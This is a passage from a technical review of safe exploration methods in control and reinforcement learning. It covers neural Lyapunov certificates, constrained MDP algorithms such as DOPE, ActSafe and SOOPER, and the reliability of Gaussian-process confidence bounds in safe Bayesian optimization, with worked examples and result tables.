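Less extreme mismatches are more common. Suppose a system with one state variable recovers from every state between −10 and 3. The level sets of v = x² are symmetric, so they can cover at most the range from −3 to 3. A function that rises more steeply on the right could certify nearly the whole region. In two dimensions, the level sets of a quadratic function are ellipses. Once the ellipse reaches a state at which the value rises, it can't grow in any direction, even those in which the system would recover from much further away.

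Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, call this a shape mismatch and propose to learn the function itself. Their candidate is

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x),

where φ is a neural network that gives zero only at the target. The network's structure ensures this, so v is positive everywhere else for any setting of the network's weights. Training then only has to make v fall along the system's paths, over as large a region as possible.

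The method starts from a level set that has passed the grid test. It samples states from a slightly larger level set and simulates where the controller would take them. If a state leads into the certified set within a fixed number of steps, it must belong to the true region of attraction. The method labels it safe and retrains the network so that the level set extends to include it. It then repeats the grid test, because retraining alone doesn't certify the new level set.

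Richards and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. The learned level set took on the shape of the true region and eventually covered most of it. It covered more than the ellipse from a standard quadratic function or the region from a sixth-degree polynomial computed with a specialized method. The polynomial certified only a small region because that method couldn't account for the limit on the motor's force.

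The certified region doesn't always grow from one round to the next, and it may stop growing before it covers the true region of attraction. Unknown dynamics are also an obstacle, because the method has to simulate states just outside the certified region, where a real robot isn't allowed to go and the learned model is least reliable. Richards and colleagues suggest simulating with the GP's best estimate. Errors in the simulation could then produce a poorly shaped Lyapunov function but not a false certificate, as long as the grid test still uses the full confidence bounds.

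### Certificates for systems with more states

Much of the later work trains a neural network controller together with its Lyapunov function, then uses a program called a verifier to prove that the function decreases along the system's trajectories. The methods described next assume known dynamics, so they show how far the certificates can scale without the added difficulty of uncertain dynamics.

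The usual training method searches for counterexamples, which are states from which the Lyapunov function's value rises, and trains the networks to remove them. The verifier has to cover whole boxes of states at once. For each box, it computes an upper bound on the worst violation, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the box and tries again. A stable controller can therefore take many hours to verify if its bounds are loose.

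Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the networks on the verifier's bounds instead of on counterexamples alone. Their method, CT-BaB, splits difficult boxes during training and passes the final boxes to the verifier. The table compares it with the best earlier method on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. In the second version of this task, the controller has to estimate the state from partial measurements, so the certificate must also cover the estimation errors.

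| Quadrotor | Variables | Earlier verification time | CT-BaB verification time | Growth of the certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State known | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| State estimated | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

Even these larger regions cover only about 1% of the volume that Shi and colleagues considered in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Training for the second case started with 44,032 boxes and ended with about 20 million, and the verifier then examined another 2.7 billion. CT-BaB concentrates on the difficult boxes, but the number of boxes still grows quickly with the number of variables. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have only handled systems with few dimensions.

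*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) aims for a function whose level sets match the true region of attraction. It uses a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function W that is 0 at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and approaches 1 at the region's border. One version of W adds up the system's distance from the target over its whole future path and maps the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the system never returns to the target, the total is infinite and W equals 1.

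A network that approximates W therefore also indicates where the border lies. The method trains on states from both sides of the border. This matters because the region of attraction can be a tiny part of the training range. For a pole balanced on a cart, it took up less than 1%, so nearly all randomly chosen states would have been outside it. The method also enlarges the training range whenever a successful path leaves it.

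The resulting regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, but the evidence was weaker for bigger systems.

| System | Variables | Evidence that the system returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three other small systems | 2 | Proof, in about 4 seconds each |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Proof, in about 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | No counterexample found; proof that the system can't leave a certain level set, in about 58 hours |
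| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million simulated runs, all successful |

The proofs leave out a very small region around the target, which the system enters and never leaves. For the quadrotor in three dimensions, every simulated run reached the target. But a longer search often still found states from which the Lyapunov function rises, so the learned function was not a valid certificate.

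Shi and colleagues verified a six-variable quadrotor in under a minute, partly because they modelled time in discrete steps. Li and colleagues worked in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound the product of the Lyapunov function's slope and the system's velocity, which makes the bounds much looser.

Verification has remained the bottleneck in 2026. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) states that neural Lyapunov functions with exact verification scale to six to twelve state variables. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) reports that high-dimensional systems are still challenging for current verifiers. The vertical-plane quadrotor is also a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The benchmark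 replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network that approximates them, to make verification easier. A proof for this network would cover the real equations only if it also accounted for the approximation error.

A system that moves in discrete steps can jump across a border without touching it. If a verifier has proved the decrease only inside a box, a state near the edge may move outside the box, where the decrease is unproven. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore also considers every state the system could reach from the box in one step. It chooses c small enough that the level set lies inside the box and no path from it can leave.

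### Growing the region when the dynamics are unknown

When the dynamics are unknown, the certificate has to hold for every model that fits the data. Prajapat and colleagues describe one way to build the initial safe region for their predictive controller, by drawing several plausible models and computing one Lyapunov function that works for all of them. The region can grow as data rule out more models.

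*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists obstacles to practical use, including the 2017 approach's need for a safe starting point, its overly cautious certificates and the poor scaling of GPs. Recent tests also remain small. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) combines a linear model, a GP that models its errors and a region based on a Lyapunov function. In simulations of a polynomial system and three connected tanks, the method improved its model without any observed safety violation, but it has not yet been tested on real hardware.

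*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) avoids the shape problem by not using a Lyapunov function. Its algorithm, SEE, keeps a list of possible next states for every state-action pair. It then computes the largest set of pairs from which the system can stay within its limits forever, whichever of the listed next states occurs. The system has to stay safe but doesn't have to settle at a target.

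SEE tries every pair in this set, which reveals the true next state for each. It then uses a Lipschitz constant to shorten the lists for pairs it hasn't tried. For example, if one pair leads to state 4 and the constant allows a neighbouring pair's result to differ by at most 2, SEE removes state 7 from the neighbour's list. With shorter lists, more pairs may qualify as safe. SEE repeats this process until neither the set nor the lists change.

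Yang and colleagues tested SEE in three simulations without noise, and it never violated a constraint. They compared its final set with the largest one possible under the true dynamics. On a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity, SEE found the entire set in 8 rounds. It found 52% of the set in 14 rounds on a pendulum, and 96% in 10 rounds on a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle.

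The double integrator also shows that slightly overestimating the Lipschitz constant as a precaution can make the method miss nearly all of the safe set. The true constant was 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, SEE still found the entire safe set, but with an estimate of 2.00, 16% above the true value, it found only 1.08%. With the higher estimate, SEE ruled out too few next states in the first rounds, so the set hardly grew and the algorithm soon ran out of new pairs to try.

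SEE is also hard to scale. It works only with finite lists of states and actions, and because finding the shortest lists is NP-hard, it uses an approximation. The approximation still takes time proportional to N³M³ in the worst case, where N is the number of state-action pairs and M is the length of the longest list. For a system with two state variables and one action, doubling the resolution of all three multiplies N by 8 and M by about 4, so the worst-case time grows about 33,000-fold. Yang and colleagues propose replacing the lists with neural networks but have not yet tested this. Like the 2017 theorem, SEE assumes that the system can start in any state it needs to measure.

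## Optimistic planning with a cautious fallback policy

A robot that steers by camera cannot use a grid of states, because every image is a new state. Another family of methods therefore certifies whole policies. These methods learn a model of the dynamics, use it to predict how much harm a policy would do over a whole run, and try only policies whose worst plausible prediction is acceptable.

### A budget for expected cost

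The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In each step the agent takes an action a in a state s, receives a reward r(s, a) and pays a cost c(s, a), which is never negative and measures harm. The next state is f(s, a) plus noise, where f is unknown. Each run, or episode, ends with a reset to a starting state. If J_r(π) and J_c(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π over an episode, the task is to

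maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the safety budget. Safe exploration adds that every policy the agent runs while learning must also satisfy J_c(π) ≤ d, including the first.

A limit on expected cost is weaker than a rule never to enter a bad state. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, each step a robot spends in a hazard zone adds 1 to its cost, and experimenters often allow a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The budget also limits only the average. A policy with a cost of zero in 95 of 100 episodes and 500 in each of the other five has an expected cost of exactly 25, so it counts as safe.

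The user can make the rule stricter by choosing a different cost. If the cost is 1 the first time the agent enters a bad state and 0 otherwise, a budget of 0.01 limits the probability of entering one to 1% per episode. A budget of zero would forbid bad states. But the proofs for the continuous methods below assume Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so in theory even the most careful policy has some chance of entering a bad state.

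### DOPE: counting what each action does

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) solves the problem for environments with few states and actions. Its algorithm starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be below the budget. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, then uses these counts to estimate the transition probabilities, with confidence bounds.

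Before each episode, DOPE computes a new policy. It makes the safety constraint pessimistic by adding a penalty to the cost of every rarely tried action. This penalty alone would keep the agent away from anything unfamiliar, so DOPE also adds a bonus to the reward of those actions and plans with the most favourable plausible transition probabilities. Using these probabilities could underestimate the cost, but the penalty is large enough to cover the difference between them and the true ones.

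At first the penalties are so large that no policy may pass the test, so DOPE runs the baseline for a number of episodes of the order of

S²AH⁴ / (d − d_b)²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode and d_b is the baseline's expected cost. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy DOPE runs is safe. With the same probability, the cumulative regret over K episodes is at most of the order of SH³√(AK)/(d − d_b), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

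One test simulated a device that plays media from a buffer of up to 20 packets. The device had to keep the buffer from running empty, but could use a fast connection in only 5 of 10 steps on average. The baseline used a fifth of this budget. Over 20 runs, DOPE stayed within the budget, and its regret soon went from growing linearly to growing with √K. An earlier safe algorithm, which added the reward bonus but did not choose favourable probabilities, had explored too little by then, and its regret was still growing linearly. An algorithm without pessimism learned fastest but exceeded the budget.

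Even with only 21 states and two actions, the formula above gives about 550,000 episodes with the baseline, ignoring constant factors. The formula also predicts that a baseline close to the budget slows learning. In the experiments, however, less cautious baselines gave slightly lower regret, probably because they performed better themselves.

### ActSafe: a certified set of policies

Counting doesn't work for a car, which never returns to exactly the same position and speed. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, model the dynamics with a GP instead. Let Pₙ(π) be the highest expected cost of policy π under any model that still fits the data. ActSafe certifies a new policy π if some certified policy π′ satisfies

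Pₙ(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz test applied to policies. D(π, π′) is an upper bound on how much the expected cost can rise if the agent switches from π′ to π, based on how differently the two policies act in the states π′ visits.

The test is very strict. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the cost per step is at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and both Lipschitz constants are 1. If the two policies differ by 0.001 in every action, D is about 100, the highest possible total cost. With a budget of 10 and Pₙ(π′) = 5, only policies within 0.00005 of π′ pass. The practical version of ActSafe drops D and accepts any policy whose own worst-case cost is within the budget.

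Like StageOpt, ActSafe expands before it optimizes. It first runs the certified policy expected to visit the states where the model is most uncertain. As this reduces the uncertainty, worst-case costs fall and more policies can be certified. The theorem guarantees safety in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. It also guarantees that after n* episodes, ActSafe can find a policy within ε of the best one in the reachable set, which here contains every policy that can be certified in a chosen number of expansion steps. The upper bound on n* grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

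As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with GPs on a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. It incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the model's best estimate did. They then replaced the GPs with neural networks and trained policies with 750,000 parameters that took camera images as input. On Safety Gym tasks with a safety cost budget of 25, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than the other methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them.

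These larger tests had no seed set. A neural network with random initial weights can't be used to certify any policy, so the robot collected data without having to stay within the budget for the first 200,000 of 5 million steps, which As and colleagues compare to a supervised trial period. In another experiment, the robot trained in a simulator first and then needed pessimism to stay safe when the physics changed.

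Restricting exploration can speed it up. On a cart-and-pole task, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million steps of exploration, while an algorithm that could enter unsafe states needed 1.25 million because it had more states to cover.

### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, optimizes for reward from the first episode. Its seed set is a single fallback policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, that stays within the budget but may perform poorly. As in GoSafe, the agent may run an uncertified policy because the fallback policy can take over partway through.

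SOOPER keeps a set of plausible models. After episode n, the learned model gives an estimate μₙ(s, a) of the next state, with standard deviation σₙ(s, a). A function is in the set if, for every state and action, it lies within β standard deviations of the estimate from every episode so far, so the set can only shrink. Before the first episode, the set might contain every function within a known maximum error of a simulator.

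The algorithm then needs a pessimistic cost estimate for an action a in state s. Finding the worst plausible model would take too much computation. SOOPER instead simulates the best-estimate model and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of every step:

Qₙ(s, a) = expected sum over t of ρᵗ · (c(sₜ, aₜ) + ω‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖).

The simulation starts in s with action a and follows the fallback policy from then on. The discount factor ρ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. If the penalty weight ω is large enough, Qₙ is at least as high as the expected cost under any plausible model.

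At each step t of a real episode, the agent takes its planned action only if

(cost so far) + ρᵗ Qₙ(s, a) < d.

Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode. The table shows the rule for a budget of 10, with all costs discounted to the start of the episode.

| Cost so far | Pessimistic future cost | Total | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 | The agent takes the action |
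| 6 | 4.2 | 10.2 | The fallback policy takes over |
| 6 | 3.6, for the second action after more data | 9.6 | The agent takes the action |

In the second row, the estimate of 4.2 might consist of a predicted cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 1.2. If new data halve the uncertainty, the penalty falls to 0.6 and the estimate to 3.6. The action is as dangerous as before, but the agent now has enough data to show that it fits the budget.

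The rule works because Qₙ covers one planned action followed by the fallback policy, so after any permitted action the agent can switch to the fallback policy and keep the expected cost within the budget. At the start of an episode, the fallback policy's expected cost is within the budget by assumption. Each permitted action preserves this condition for the next step. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode.

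A single episode can still exceed it. In the first row, the future cost of 3.5 might be the average of 2 and 5, in which case the episode would cost 8 or 11 in total, depending on the noise.

### Planning in a world that ends early

Between real episodes, SOOPER trains its next policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. Simulated episodes have no safety constraint, but each one ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the fallback policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to the least the fallback policy would earn from that state under any plausible model.

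For example, suppose a shortcut would earn a reward of 40, but the switching rule would interrupt it after the agent had earned 5, at a point from which the fallback policy earns at least 20 more. A longer route earns 28 and never triggers the rule. In the simulated world the shortcut is worth only 25, so the agent learns the longer route. The problem no longer has a constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning method can train the agent.

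If the agent always chose the longer route, it would never find out whether the shortcut is safe. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward of every simulated step:

r(s, a) + (η₁ + η₂)‖σₙ(s, a)‖.

The first weight, η₁, encourages ordinary exploration, because an uncertain route may earn more than the model predicts. The second, η₂, encourages expansion, because data from uncertain states lower the pessimistic cost estimates, which delays the takeover. If the bonuses add 1 to the longer route and 5 to the shortcut, the values become 29 and 30. The agent now starts along the shortcut, and the fallback policy takes over where the rule requires it. After a few such episodes, the cost estimate may have fallen enough for the agent to complete the shortcut and earn 40.

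The bonus thus serves the same purpose as SafeOpt's expanders without requiring a list of them. Exploration also depends partly on the goal, because the planner won't choose an uncertain route with a very low reward for its bonus alone. An earlier algorithm, SAILR, also ended planning episodes when the fallback policy took over, but its user had to choose the final reward by hand. Its guarantee of a good policy also depended on takeovers becoming rare, and the analysis gave no conditions under which they would.

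### What the regret bound covers

Let π* be the best policy within the budget. SOOPER's cumulative regret over N episodes is the total expected reward it loses compared with π*, including during takeovers. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of the order of

γ^(7/2) √N,

where γ is the information gain from about N log N measurements. If γ grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode goes to zero.

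Every episode counts towards this total. ActSafe's theorem applies only to the policy found at the end, so it does not limit the number of useless episodes before then. DOPE's bound also covers performance during learning, but only for problems with a small set of states.

The proof divides each episode's regret into two parts. The first is what π* would lose if it had to obey the switching rule. Since π* is safe, the fallback policy takes over from it only because the agent is uncertain, and this stops happening as the agent learns. The second is the gap between the policy SOOPER plans and the best policy for the simulated world that ends early. The model's uncertainty along the paths the agent takes limits both parts, and following those paths reduces that uncertainty.

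The bound describes a trend but is little guide to what happens over a realistic number of episodes. For a pendulum, with two state variables and one action, the bound on γ for a squared exponential kernel is (log N)⁴. If all constants were 1, the bound on the average regret would fall below 1 only after about 10⁶⁰ episodes. With a Matérn kernel and the growth rate given earlier, the bound on the average regret would fall only if ν were above 9, whereas the drone experiments used ν = 3/2.

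### Assumptions that keep the best policy within reach

The regret bound compares SOOPER with the best of all safe policies, whereas SafeOpt is compared only with the best decision in the reachable set. This stronger result depends on assumptions about the fallback policy, the noise and the budget.

The fallback policy must have an expected future cost no higher than that of π* from every state. Suppose π* has incurred a cost of 6 from a budget of 10 and would incur 3 more, but the fallback policy would incur 5 from the same state. The switching rule then uses a total of at least 11, so the fallback policy takes over however accurate the model becomes. For example, a racing line might pass through a gap at a speed that a fallback policy trained to drive slowly can't handle. In such cases, SOOPER would approach the best policy that always leaves enough budget to switch to the fallback, but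 it could not reach π*.

A user can't check this assumption directly because it refers to the unknown π*. The assumption is also demanding, because a policy that is cautious from the start may perform poorly in states it would never have entered by itself.

The second assumption is that every next state includes independent Gaussian noise. The proof needs the noise to blur small errors in the model. If two models predict next states 0.01 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the possible outcomes overlap almost completely and the expected costs can't differ much. With a standard deviation of 0.001 they hardly overlap. The required penalty weight is therefore inversely proportional to the noise:

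ω = C · ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 + √m)β / R,

where m is the number of state variables, R is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the highest cost per step or the GP's initial variance, whichever is larger. With ρ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2, R = 0.1 and C = 1, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds almost 6 to the cost of each step, which would use up most of a budget of 10 in a single step.

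*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* states that the result extends to other noise with similarly thin tails. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that with such an extension of their own closely related algorithm, the number of episodes needed could grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

The third assumption is that π* stays strictly below the budget. Otherwise the slightest uncertainty could trigger a takeover at the point where π* has no margin left. Let g be the smallest margin that would remain at any time if the fallback policy took over after π*'s next action. The regret bound contains a term proportional to 1/g², so a margin ten times smaller makes this term 100 times larger. Many constrained problems have their optimum exactly at the budget, because using more of it allows a higher reward. For these problems, the theorem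 can compare SOOPER only with policies that stay slightly below the budget.

The proof also requires the fallback policy to choose its actions partly at random, so that its data are informative about the actions π* would take. The regret bound contains a constant that grows very quickly as this randomness shrinks. For a single action between −1 and 1, the constant's main factor is about 3,000 if the fallback's actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 10⁸⁷ if the standard deviation is 0.1.

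### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The main benchmark had five simulated tasks, including robots that had to avoid obstacles or keep their joints within limits. The fallback policies came from simulators with deliberately inaccurate physics. For a race car, for example, the training model ignored how the tyres interact with the ground. SOOPER then learned under the correct physics, as did SAILR and two standard CMDP methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. All methods started from the same fallback policy. The experimenters repeated each test with five random seeds and estimated the average reward and cost from batches of 128 runs.

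SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the budget.

| Further test | Source of the fallback policy | Result for SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole, seen through a camera | Training on images under altered physics | Within budget, close to the best possible reward |
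| Steering a robot past hazards | 2 million recorded transitions | Within budget, better than all competitors |
| Real race car | Physics simulator | Within budget, about twice the fallback policy's reward |
| Real race car | 25,000 recorded transitions | Within budget, close to the best possible reward |

In the camera test, the agent received three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. A network trained beforehand compressed them into a short list of numbers, and SOOPER learned how those numbers change over time.

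The real car was small and remote-controlled, and it received 60 commands a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The penalty for hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted more. The car was also penalised for leaving the arena. Delays in the steering and the tracking cameras made the task harder. Each version of the experiment used five random seeds.

Further simulations tested parts of the method separately. When planning episodes continued after the fallback policy took over, costs remained high on the race-car and pole tasks because the agent never learned to avoid triggering the fallback. The fallback policy was also a useful starting point for learning. With a goal half the usual size, versions trained from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. A version that started from the pretrained policy but used simple braking as its fallback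 stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

The experimenters also disturbed every action with uniform random noise of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. This noise is neither Gaussian nor simply added to the next state, and the fallback policies had not been trained with it. SOOPER still stayed within the budget on all benchmark tasks, without losing performance.

### Neural networks in place of the proven model

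The theorem requires confidence bounds that contain the true dynamics, and the proof of the regret bound assumes a bounded RKHS norm, as for a GP. In the experiments, SOOPER instead trained an ensemble of neural networks on the same data and used the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. The networks can agree and all be wrong, so the safety guarantee applies only if the ensemble is well calibrated. The experimenters found the spread reliable in practice but did not prove that it covers the true dynamics. They also measured undiscounted costs, while the theorem bounds discounted ones.

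The penalty and bonus weights became tuning parameters. On the pole task, a higher penalty weight made SOOPER stay within the budget more reliably but perform worse. An intermediate bonus worked best, because the agent explored too little to expand its safe region with a smaller one and spent too many episodes exploring with a larger one.

Vignola and colleagues regard this tuning, and the caution built into the cost penalties, as the main weaknesses of such methods. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples several complete models from the GP and accepts a policy only if it stays within a slightly reduced budget in every model. It also replaces the bonus with a requirement that each episode visit sufficiently uncertain states. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the agent runs that policy.

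The safety proof needs at least one of the drawn models to be close to the truth everywhere. The number of models required is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ))),

where B limits the RKHS norm and φ depends on the kernel and on how close the model must be. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, this is about 66,000 models for two state variables and 1.5 billion for four. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, and they also ran a neural-network version on real hardware. Their theorem guarantees a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes, but unlike SOOPER's, it doesn't limit the regret along the way.

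## When the confidence bounds behind the certificate are wrong

SOOPER uses neural networks without a proof that their confidence bounds contain the true dynamics. The older methods use Gaussian processes, for which valid bounds exist, but most experiments with them also lack a proof that the bounds used are valid. If the unknown function falls outside the bounds, the safety proof no longer applies, and the user may discover the error only through the damage it causes.

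Fiedler and colleagues trace the problem to β, the width of the bounds in standard deviations. In the proofs, β comes from a formula, but the programs used a constant: 2 in the drone flights and in SafeMDP, 3 in GoSafe, and 4 in an early version of GoSafeOpt. Engineers used constants because the formulas often gave bounds too wide to explore with. But the guarantee doesn't hold with a constant, and nobody can tune the constant safely, because an engineer may learn that a value is too small only after a crash.

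### How often a factor of 2 fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bounds alone. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and 10,000 noisy data sets for each function. With β = 2, the function went outside the bounds somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which suggests that the bounds failed very often for some functions and hardly ever for many others.

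A bound can be wrong at a point the algorithm would never try, so they also ran SafeOpt itself and counted unsafe trials. The table covers 100 functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs on each. Performance is 0% if the final decision is only just safe and 100% if it reaches the true maximum.

| How the algorithm certified decisions | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
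|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

With β = 2, about one run in 25 included an unsafe trial, but on the worst function more than one in four did. The worst function matters because SafeOpt's theorem guarantees safety for every function that meets its assumptions, and a user can't tell beforehand which kind of function a machine or patient has.

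### What valid bounds cost

The rows with a norm limit show Real-β-SafeOpt, which is SafeOpt with a factor that a computer can evaluate after each trial:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √(2(Iₜ + ln(1/δ))).

Here B is again the norm limit and R is the size of the noise. The term Iₜ = ½ ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) replaces γ and is the information the measurements so far have actually provided.

The bounds are still wide, mainly because of the norm limit B. Suppose R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, and the algorithm has measured a seed once, so the model's standard deviation there is about 0.1. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.2 below the estimate. With the valid formula, it is 0.6 below for B = 2.5, 1.4 below for B = 10 and 2.4 below for B = 20. The seed can certify a neighbour only if its estimated value exceeds the threshold by more than this gap. Many seeds don't exceed it by that much, which is why 30% of the runs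 with a correct limit never started.

None of the million runs with each of the two valid limits included an unsafe trial. The guarantee allowed up to 1% of runs to include one, so the valid bounds were more conservative than necessary on these functions.

### Why nobody knows the norm

Fiedler and colleagues knew that the norm was 10 in the experiment because they had built the functions themselves. An engineer tuning a real drone would not know the norm, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no way to derive an upper limit on it from ordinary engineering knowledge.

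None of the several ways to write the norm helps here. Some approximate it from the function's values at finitely many points, but they need exact values and generally give only lower limits. For many kernels, the norm is also a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, with the most weight on fast oscillations. This form gives a rough idea of what the norm measures, but nobody knows the frequencies in the relation between a drone's gains and its position error.

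Even a plot of the function would not be enough to judge its norm. For example, under a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, a bump of height 1 with the shape exp(−x²/2s²) has a norm of 1 if s is 1, 1.26 if s is 0.75, and 2.36 if s is 0.71. If s is 0.7, the bump looks almost identical to the one with s = 0.71, but it doesn't belong to the kernel's function space, so no finite limit on the norm is valid.

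The algorithm needs a numerical bound on the norm, which the usual defence of the norm assumption doesn't provide. The defence is that functions in the space can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, at least for common kernels on a bounded range of settings. This is true, but the approximating function may have a very large norm.

Setting a very high limit to be careful can keep the algorithm from starting. As the table shows, a limit of only twice the true norm did this in two thirds of the runs. A limit of a quarter of the true norm allowed unsafe trials in 13% of the runs on the worst function. Fiedler and colleagues add that without a practical sense of the norm, a user can't tell what would count as a very high limit.

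### Certifying with a noise limit and a slope

Their own remedy, LoSBO (for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization"), removes the Gaussian process from the safety test. Like the automotive algorithm described earlier, it certifies every decision x for which

yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h,

where yₜ is the latest measurement and E is the largest possible measurement error. Suppose a measurement returns 1.3, E is 0.3, L is 1 and h is 0. The true value is then at least 1, so every decision within a distance of 1 is safe. If E and L are correct, this holds with certainty, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability.

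LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process's confidence bounds to choose among the certified decisions, with β = 2 in the experiments. If those bounds are wrong, the algorithm wastes a trial but stays safe, so the user may change β or the kernel even during a run. This explains how LoSBO could beat the other algorithms in the table without an unsafe trial.

The comparison favoured LoSBO in one respect, because every algorithm received a Lipschitz constant computed from the true function, plus 10%. SafeOpt with valid bounds would keep its probabilistic safety guarantee even if the noise had no strict limit, but LoSBO's safety depends on E and L alone. If L were really 2, the measurement of 1.3 would certify a radius of only 0.5, and a user who believed L was 1 could try a harmful decision.

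Many kinds of noise also have no largest value. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and E is three times that, 0.3. The chance that at least one measurement is too high by more than E is 2.7% in 20 trials and 24% in 200.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can at least judge these two numbers. E describes a sensor, and L describes how sensitive the machine is to its settings, which physical knowledge or a detailed simulation may reveal. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. They regard both numbers as unknown in practice and consider the Lipschitz constant L about as hard to estimate as the norm.

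LoSBO's theorem guarantees only safety, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the algorithm fails to explore properly on some functions, although they never encountered one. LoSBO can also cause false alarms. If the noise can reach 0.3, a safe decision with a true value of 0.1 may return −0.2, and an operator might trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E to 0.6 prevents this, because every certified decision then has a true value of at least 0.3, but it also reduces the certified radius in the example from 1 to 0.7.

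LoSBO's certified set is a collection of balls around the measured decisions, so an ordinary optimizer can search each ball without a grid, which is an advantage with more parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB does this, and Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with up to ten parameters. On functions of one variable, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt.

### Estimating the norm from data

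Another group of researchers keeps the norm and tries to learn it during the run. Data alone can give a lower limit on the norm but not an upper one. The norm of the GP's mean function tends to approach the true norm from below as measurements accumulate, so using it directly would make the algorithm too optimistic.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, fill the gap with random functions. The algorithm generates many functions that agree with the measurements, up to noise, and vary randomly elsewhere. It knows the norm of each, because it built them from kernel bumps. A neural network trained on such functions proposes a limit for the true norm, and the algorithm accepts the proposal only if it is at least the average norm of the q random functions plus

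(highest norm − lowest norm) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2q)).

If 1,000 random functions have norms from 2 to 8 with an average of 5, and δ is 0.01, the limit must be at least 5.3. Such a limit is correct with probability 99%, as long as the true norm is no higher than the average over infinitely many such random functions. This is a strong condition, because a machine whose response is rougher than the average random function would violate it.

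The 2025 method relaxes the condition. It assumes that the true norm is like one more draw from the distribution that produced the random norms, so the true function may be rougher than average. The algorithm sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards the highest, nearly 80 of them, and uses the next highest as the limit, or the neural network's estimate if that is higher. With the settings in the experiments, Tokmak and colleagues guarantee at least an 89% probability that all trials are safe. The confidence in this guarantee is 99% rather than 100% because the random functions could be an unlucky sample.

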